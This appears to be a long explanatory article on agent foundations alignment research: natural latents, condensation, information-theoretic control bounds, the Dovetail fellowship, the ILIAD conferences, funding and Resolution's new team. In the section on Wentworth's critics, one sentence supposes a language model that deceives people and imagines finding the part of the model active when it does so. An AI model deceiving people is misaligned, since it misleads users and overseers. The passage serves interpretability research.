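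Alice and Bob must also divide the observations in the same way. If the two copies of T in the first example go in one group and the two noise bits in the other, the groups are independent, so a constant is a natural latent and T no longer is, although the data haven't changed. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separated in space or time. That choice is reasonable for physical objects but less obvious for something like fairness.

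A more serious problem is that the two agents must make exactly the same predictions, which no human and AI ever will. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a June 2024 post, Wentworth and Lorell showed that approximate agreement may not be enough. In their example, Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, so their latents differ by a million bits.

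Some readers replied that this is how it should be, because one short scientific paper can change how a researcher thinks about an entire system. The example also depends on a measure that treats two very different beliefs as close. A month later Wentworth and Lorell added a bound for one way of constructing latents, but it is weak and gets worse with more variables. That August, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* presented a theorem about latents that stay natural when the weights in a mixture change. In the 2025 discussion of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell still acknowledged that the main result isn't robust on this point.

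Many observations have no natural latent. An exact one requires some function of X₁ to always equal some function of X₂, and a little noise usually rules this out. In the example with the unreliable instrument, only constant functions meet this requirement. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the problem to two older measures from information theory. One measures the information that two people can extract separately, and the other measures the information needed to explain why their observations agree. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal.

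*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how good an approximation can be for Gaussian (bell-curve) measurements X₁ and X₂ with correlation ρ. If a latent accounts for all of their correlation, each measurement alone must on average leave out at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of what the two together reveal about the latent. With a correlation of 0.5, this minimum is 0.29 bits, more than the 0.21 bits the measurements share. With a correlation of 0.99, it is 0.50 bits, but the measurements share 2.8 bits. Useful shared concepts therefore need observations that overlap heavily.

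The same limit appears in one of Wentworth and Lorell's intuitive examples, where the unknown bias of a die is a natural latent between one run of 500 rolls and the next. A second run of equal length halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. This error persists as the runs get longer, but it becomes a smaller fraction of the information they have in common.

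### A proof that failed and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser definition, under which a latent may contain random noise as long as both observations give the same information about it. These "stochastic" latents are easier to look for in data. In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the stricter kind used in the later paper, where each observation nearly determines the latent. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors at most about nine times as large.

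Two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample to one of the steps, which replaces a latent with a fresh draw based on one observation alone. The theorems in the September paper don't use this step. By the end of October, Lorell had proved a version of it with a different measure of error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). In that version, each of the new latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the original latent's errors. Lorell wasn't sure that the rest of the theory should switch to this measure, and the larger result remained unproved.

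Language models eventually proved that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, reported spending about a month getting them to write the proof in Lean, with a factor of 1,771 instead of nine. Readers soon used AI models to lower the factor to 96. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2, and one reader has a Lean proof that it is at least 1.948. The size of the factor matters in practice. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with total error below 0.1 bits. A factor of 1,771 allows an error of almost 1.8 bits, a bound too loose to be useful for a one-bit concept like T.

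Demski had worried about gaps between what an AI claims in English and what Lean has verified. The check was unusually good here because another reader had already written the conjecture in Lean without AI, and the proof also worked for that version. But Lorell had not studied the proof closely and could not say why the result had been so hard to prove. Lorell hopes a proof with a smaller factor will be easier to learn from. One reader who worked on the problem doubted that it mattered much to the wider programme.

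### Evidence from neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds converge on concepts in practice. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Interpretability researchers find features in neural networks that people can recognise. Engineers can merge networks and still get one that works. In 2024, Huh and colleagues presented evidence that different networks largely converge on common internal representations.

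None of this shows that networks contain natural latents. Two networks have similar representations if, for example, they treat the same pairs of images as alike. To find a natural latent, a researcher would have to specify two sets of observations, identify an internal variable that makes them independent, and check that each set determines that variable. Networks may also converge for other reasons, such as similar training data and methods. Even if they converge with each other, they may not converge with people.

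Theory gives some reason to expect networks to learn natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can have, so a network with limited room to pass information along should tend to keep it. It also contains the most information that any redundant latent can have, so a network that has to cope when some of its inputs are missing should tend to keep it too. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition, and their paper doesn't test it on any network. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests checking trained networks for a predicted pattern, in which the best shared concept of two views of an object loses features one at a time, instead of gradually blurring, as the views overlap less.

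### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people's concepts form systems. The concept "tree" covers a whole object, "branch" covers part of it, and both help to explain what someone sees. Sam Eisenstat, formerly a researcher at MIRI, developed condensation, a theory of such systems. His work on it made Wentworth's programme seem urgent to Demski.

Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk answers from notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk has to fetch every notebook that bears on any of a visitor's questions. The aim is to arrange the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible, whichever questions come up. Ordinary compression would minimise the total text, but might leave one dense volume that the clerk has to fetch every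 time.

The two accurate instruments from earlier show the difference. Suppose visitors may ask for X₁, X₂ or both. If one notebook holds T, N₁ and N₂, the clerk carries three bits for every request, although either record alone contains only two. If X₁ and X₂ have separate notebooks, the clerk carries two bits for one record but four for both, because T appears twice. The best arrangement puts T in a shared notebook and each noise bit in its own. The clerk then carries two bits for one record and three for both, which is the minimum in every case. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation.

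Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data match. A latent in one condensation, together with all the more general latents above it, determines the corresponding group in the other, and vice versa. A weaker theorem covers imperfect condensations, in which information may leak into neighbouring concepts.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, worked out how the two theories are related. A natural latent gives a simple condensation with one shared concept, and Wentworth and Lorell's result about agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Conversely, a condensation contains a natural latent for every subset of the observations, but this latent is often weak, and recovering it may take all but one of the observations. Their main example has 36 points in four clusters, arranged in two groups.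 Condensation gives separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share.

Condensation is therefore more general, but its guarantees also depend on favourable data. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) wants less artificial examples than the dice used so far. The strongest uniqueness results need large-scale concepts to be well separated from small-scale ones, and a tree and its branches may not be. Random walks pose a similar problem because their paths can be divided into nested intervals in many ways. The latents from two such divisions don't match one to one, although a few latents from one determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat thinks this looser correspondence may still be informative.

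### Wentworth's case against the rest of the field

In December 2024 Wentworth published a post-mortem on the alignment field. He argued that most researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives, and compared them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He said easy problems produce visible results, which attract recruits and money, while newcomers who try the hard ones tend to get stuck and leave. He wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can find a way to approach the hard problems.

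One commenter replied that physicists succeed because experiments correct them. Critics make the same point against agent foundations in general. The commenter also objected to natural abstraction in particular. Temperature is supposed to be a model natural concept, yet for almost all of human history nobody had a precise idea of it, even though people's brains were much the same as now. The theorems allow for this, because they apply only to agents that make the same predictions, and people in 1600 would not have predicted the behaviour of a gas as a modern physicist does. But the example does mean that general intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI has a particular concept.

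Other critics doubted the last step of Wentworth's plan, because a trained AI may be a mass of heuristics with no separate search process to retarget. A defender of the programme answered that even researchers who study only today's language models need to know what they are looking for. For instance, a part of a model that is active when the model deceives someone may also be active when it processes information about other people's lies. This is a good reason to want a theory of concepts, but it doesn't show that natural latents are the right theory.

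Wentworth's latest published plan, *The Plan* (2025), has the same goal, but natural latents are no longer his main focus. He calls them a foothold and is looking for the next one. The theory identifies which information matters at a distance, but not how best to represent it. For example, it might show that voltage and current belong in a description of a circuit, but it gives little insight into the law that relates them. He is even less sure how a trained network comes to represent patterns in the world. He expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck even when AI does much of the work, because somebody has to tell real progress from worthless output.

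A commenter on the plan objected that Wentworth was generalising from too few examples, and that the concepts people most want an AI to have may be the least natural. Love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and so may the way people would revise their values if they thought about them for longer. An AI that predicts people well would need to model what they find funny, so it may still be able to learn these concepts. But natural latents could identify them only if each of several separate observations nearly determined them, and the worked examples so far are gases, dice and coins.

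## Dovetail, the ILIAD conferences and who pays for the work

Kosoy and Wentworth already had their own research programmes when MIRI closed its team, but newcomers to agent foundations need funding for months of study before they can contribute. In September 2024 Alex Altair, an independent researcher and former MIRI fellow, offered to pay for this study in a call for fellows, *Work with me on agent foundations*. The job paid $25 an hour for about 20 hours a week over three months, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many independent AI safety researchers.

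Altair accepted three of the fourteen applicants, along with one person from an earlier project, and named the group Dovetail. His *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* lists its output by March 2025 as four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. The group had no papers because, in his view, it had no real results yet. He added that he hadn't produced a result of his own in three years of research. Short fellowships that do lead to papers mostly train a small model and report what happened, and agent foundations has no equivalent. He also blamed himself for letting the four fellows choose separate projects, because they then collaborated less and he couldn't follow all the work.

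Altair now leads the group with Alfred Harwood, a physicist whose doctorate was on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. They ran further rounds in 2025 and 2026 with a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research.

### What good performance implies about a system

Dovetail studies what a system must contain if it reliably brings about some outcome. People can observe an AI's behaviour more easily than they can understand its internals, so a theorem that let them infer structure from behaviour would be useful. One of the few existing results of this kind comes from control theory. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, then at MIT, published an early version in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999).

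Let X be the initial state of some environment, A the action a controller takes, and Y the state that results. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I(X; A) is the number of bits that the action reveals about the initial state. A controller is blind if this number is zero, meaning that its action doesn't depend on the state at all. The theorem states that

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A),

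where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. Each further bit of reduction requires at least one bit of information about the environment.

The proof starts with the cases in which the controller chooses one particular action. Within those cases it behaves exactly like a blind controller that always chooses that action, so entropy falls by at most B. Averaging over all actions gives H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ B. By the definition of mutual information, H(X) = H(X | A) + I(X; A). Learning the action cannot on average increase uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y | A). Combining these gives the theorem.

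Dovetail's explainer, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A player who can't see the computer's string can lower the output's entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94, while a player who sees the whole string can match it every time and lower the entropy to zero.

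A fixed guess can at most merge two strings into one output, so B is 1 bit in this game. A player who removes all 5 bits of entropy must therefore have at least 4 bits of information about the computer's string. But a player who sees two of the five bits can remove only about 0.4 bits of entropy. This is less than B, so the theorem does not show that this player has any information, even though the player does.

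Even when the theorem applies, mutual information is much less than a world model. The explainer compares a blind controller to earplugs and an informed one to noise-cancelling headphones, which must register incoming sound to cancel it, though nobody would call them agents. It suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but doesn't claim that it is enough.

Entropy is also an odd measure of success, because most goals are not about making the world predictable. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, by a fellow in Dovetail's 2026 round, gives the example of someone who has to go out suitably dressed for the weather. A blind policy of always staying at home makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so B is as large as it can be and the theorem implies nothing about a person who takes an umbrella exactly when it rains. The fellow proved a version that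 instead measures how far the outcomes are from a chosen goal. Staying at home then counts as failure, and the theorem implies that the person with the umbrella has information about the weather. The new bound has an extra correction term. The fellow relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the proofs.

Altair's call of September 2024 listed an extension from entropy to utility as a possible project. This result, less than two years later, comes close to that but still concerns only information. Another fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, worked on a stronger kind of theorem from Richens and colleagues. Under it, a policy that can achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. According to Dovetail's list of closing talks, Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.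 The required set of goals remains a weak point, and Dovetail (2025) asked applicants to look for a more plausible one.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes its approach as a bet that mathematics is a more efficient way to find out what makes an AI system safe than experiments on existing models. Altair defended this approach on LessWrong in August 2025, in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. He argued that the field studies a real phenomenon but uses almost entirely mathematical methods. Nobody can experiment on powerful agents, because they don't exist and building them for that purpose would be reckless. He thought experiments on today's models couldn't fill the gap, because those models don't yet show the behaviour he wants to understand. Altair believes people have already seen enough agents to work out a theory of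 agency by thinking about what it is, as Alan Turing did for computation in 1936.

The longest reply came from a commenter who has since deleted their account. The commenter argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that didn't, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. They added that humans and language models are both at least somewhat agentic, so a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be reliable about a future AI. Another reader answered that Galileo, Einstein and Claude Shannon's information theory all owed a great deal to armchair reasoning. The commenter agreed that such reasoning can start a theory, but replied that physicists kept those theories because experiments later supported them.

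Nate Showell, another commenter on LessWrong, compared agent foundations to string theory. He wrote that both fields study subjects that experiments can't reach, extremely high energies for string theory and idealised superintelligence for agent foundations. Altair replied that he wanted a theory of agency in general, one that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is hard to reconcile with his essay unless the predictions come much later than the theory. Showell asked for an example of such a prediction. Cole Wyeth, who also works in the field, offered his own prediction that language models would approximate Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor behind AIXI, without special training. Experiments appear to support this, though Wyeth called the connection very loose.

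An experiment could show that the definitions in a theorem such as Touchette and Lloyd's don't help to recognise agents, even though it can't refute the theorem itself. Researchers might find, for example, that mutual information is just as high in systems that fail as soon as conditions change as in systems that adapt. Altair's argument gives no reason to put off such tests, because they need only small trained systems, not powerful ones.

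In June 2026 Ian Sperber, who had recently begun studying the field, made a different complaint in *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*. He compared some of the field's writing to that of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who expressed his ideas about desire in algebraic notation. Sperber's main example was Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries". Critch begins with an employee who keeps work separate from private life, and later defines a boundary as an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. Sperber liked the concept but thought the formula gave it unjustified precision. He wanted theorists to state their assumptions as axioms so that others could judge them.

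Readers objected that Sperber offered few examples, and that he accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism. His complaint doesn't fit Kosoy's theorems or the natural latents paper, both of which state their assumptions exactly. One reader who sympathised with him asked, more usefully, why nobody has checked whether Google's Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian, or whether Claude's weights contain natural abstractions, given that the field's mathematics is supposed to apply to any agent. Sperber said he was not against agent foundations. Like MIRI, he prioritises regulation that would prevent superintelligence, at least until there are strong guarantees of its safety.

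### Conferences and proceedings

Theorists also lacked places to meet and publish. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, first took place in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024, two months after MIRI's team left. Tickets were free, and participants could propose and lead their own sessions. The listed speakers included Garrabrant, Wentworth and Kosoy (ILIAD, 2024). The five tracks covered agent foundations, singular learning theory (a geometric theory of how neural networks learn), computational mechanics (which studies how physical processes store and use information), causal models of incentives and, in a track run by Wentworth, how everything fits together.

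About 120 people attended the first conference. The second, ODYSSEY, took place at the same venue in August 2025, and its organizers again announced plans for more than 100 people. ODYSSEY added topics closer to the work of AI companies, such as how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. ILIAD therefore brought agent foundations researchers into a larger community of theorists without giving them a conference of their own.

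Agent foundations researchers also held smaller meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, including the one in spring 2025 that left Demski more hopeful. For the meeting of 2–6 March 2026, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) planned for about 35 people and limited the programme to fundamental mathematical research on agency. Newcomers and researchers in neighbouring fields gain more from the large conference, but 35 people who share a subject can discuss proofs in much more detail.

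The organisers also tried to set up a publication. Much theoretical alignment research appears only on forums, where comments arrive within hours but nobody is obliged to read carefully. Academic journals provide careful readers, but they are slow and often have no reviewers who know the subject. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reported that the first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The organisers had assigned reviews at random among the people who submitted papers, so many reviewed work outside their expertise.

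For the second issue, the organisers aimed to finish reviews within two months and planned to pay reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an exceptional one. A reviewer would also write a second abstract for each accepted paper, telling readers what the reviewer would have liked to know before starting it. With about 25 submissions and two reviews each, the basic payments would come to about $10,000, so money is a smaller obstacle than the limited time of the few people able to judge the work. If the experiment went well, they hoped to start a permanent journal.

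AFFINE, by contrast, discouraged participants from producing anything. Its first seminar brought thirty people to a country house in the Czech Republic for a month in 2026, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. Like Wentworth, the organisers worry that newcomers drift towards easier problems, and they blame the pressure for quick output. Participants kept trying to produce things until the organisers told them outright not to expect much progress in a month. The participants did most of the teaching themselves, using an app to list the topics they could explain. A month later, they gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. It will take years to find out whether they do better research.

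### From one payroll to many grants

MIRI's team had a single employer that paid its researchers and handled the administration. Within weeks of the team's closure, Demski had to appeal publicly for funding. Kosoy later applied for funding for a third CORAL researcher and received none. Altair had no institution to receive his first grant, so the Long-Term Future Fund paid $60,000 into his personal bank account and he declared it as his own income for tax. Before the money arrived, he was already paying one future fellow himself. At $25 an hour, the whole grant would pay for 2,400 hours of research, a little more than one person working full time for a year.

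Altair also opened a Patreon page for small monthly donations, but asked people who earn their living in AI safety not to contribute, because taxes and fees would leave the field with less money overall. He wanted to pay someone to write two classic theorems about control in Lean, but gave up because the likely price was far more than he thought the work was worth.

ARIA's grant allowed Dovetail to pay fellows more but came with conditions. In 2025 the group offered ten-week fellowships at a rate equivalent to £36,000 a year and said it would extend some to a full year. For 2026 it raised the rate to £30 an hour, or £62,400 a year, but could accept only UK residents, who had to finish by mid-August (Dovetail, 2026). Extensions depended on finding more money. At £30 an hour, six fellows working full time for ten weeks would cost £72,000.

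Dovetail estimates that fellows need about six weeks to learn the background, which leaves four weeks of a ten-week fellowship for research. The umbrella result came out of the 2026 round, so a short fellowship can produce a theorem, at least with AI assistance. But a funder who pays for ten weeks at a time spends most of the money on training, and loses much of the value of that training if the fellows then have to find other jobs.

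AFFINE has even less funding. It has asked for two months of minimum-wage pay for three organisers, and money for the next event, on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. The organisers have scheduled a second seminar for January and want to start a longer fellowship. Eventually they hope to build a hub that would help create several research organisations.

### Resolution and the case for an institution

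In 2026 agent foundations gained a place at a much richer organisation, Resolution (formerly Sequent), which does alignment research and has a large base in Berkeley. Some of its founders had worked on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran a £30 million research programme called the Alignment Project. The others came from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, and include Jesse Hoogland, who had led the singular learning theory track at the first ILIAD. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it has $160 million from the large philanthropic funder previously known as Open Philanthropy. That is more than 2,600 times Dovetail's first grant, but it has to pay for all of Resolution's research.

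In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a group of theorists announced that they were joining Resolution, partly to find out whether AI could speed up their research, which Resolution can afford to try. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 478* (2026) that another Resolution project had used AI agents to write about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, formalising a major theorem from geometry on which singular learning theory depends. The computing cost an estimated $135,000, more than twice the grant that had paid for Dovetail's first fellows. Independent researchers can also get proofs from commercial models, as Demski and Lorell have shown, but they can't work on this scale.

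The new team had reservations about joining Resolution, which wants to automate alignment research, because the same methods might help others build more capable AI sooner. The team's best guess was that Resolution would avoid such work, but it asked readers not to treat its decision to join as an endorsement of everything the organisation does.

Richard Ngo, who previously worked at OpenAI, raised a different concern. By his own account in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he accepted a post in agent foundations at Resolution, which then withdrew the offer because its leaders feared that his public political opinions would put off other recruits. Ngo argued that research on basic questions depends on tolerance for unusual thinking, and that the whole field could become narrower if the best-funded organisation becomes the centre of principled alignment research but lacks that tolerance. Some readers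 thought Resolution was right to worry about its other employees. Ngo has a personal interest in the dispute, but his argument about concentration doesn't depend on who was right, since any dominant employer would have the same influence over what people study.

Independent groups have already shown that they can catch each other's mistakes. Harwood of Dovetail, with Jeremy Gillen, found the error in Wentworth and Lorell's proof about natural latents. Colleagues in one institution might have found it too, but they are more likely to share assumptions, and outsiders could not have checked the proof if it had been kept private, as MIRI's research habitually was. Having several groups also meant that the field survived the closure of MIRI's team.

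But these researchers still depend on funders, even without an employer. Under ARIA's terms, Dovetail's 2026 fellows had to live in certain places and stop by a set date. An institution that offered multi-year contracts would give researchers time to use what they learn in the first six weeks, and people like Altair would not have to run payroll through a personal bank account. Much of this is possible without everyone working for the same employer. The fiscal sponsorship that MIRI refused its departing team would have covered the administration, and longer grants to several small groups would provide the time.

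Resolution can now offer a salary and a large computing budget, so it is an obvious place to go for a theorist who wants both. But its agent foundations team is in much the same position as MIRI's was, as one part of an organisation whose leaders give priority to other work.
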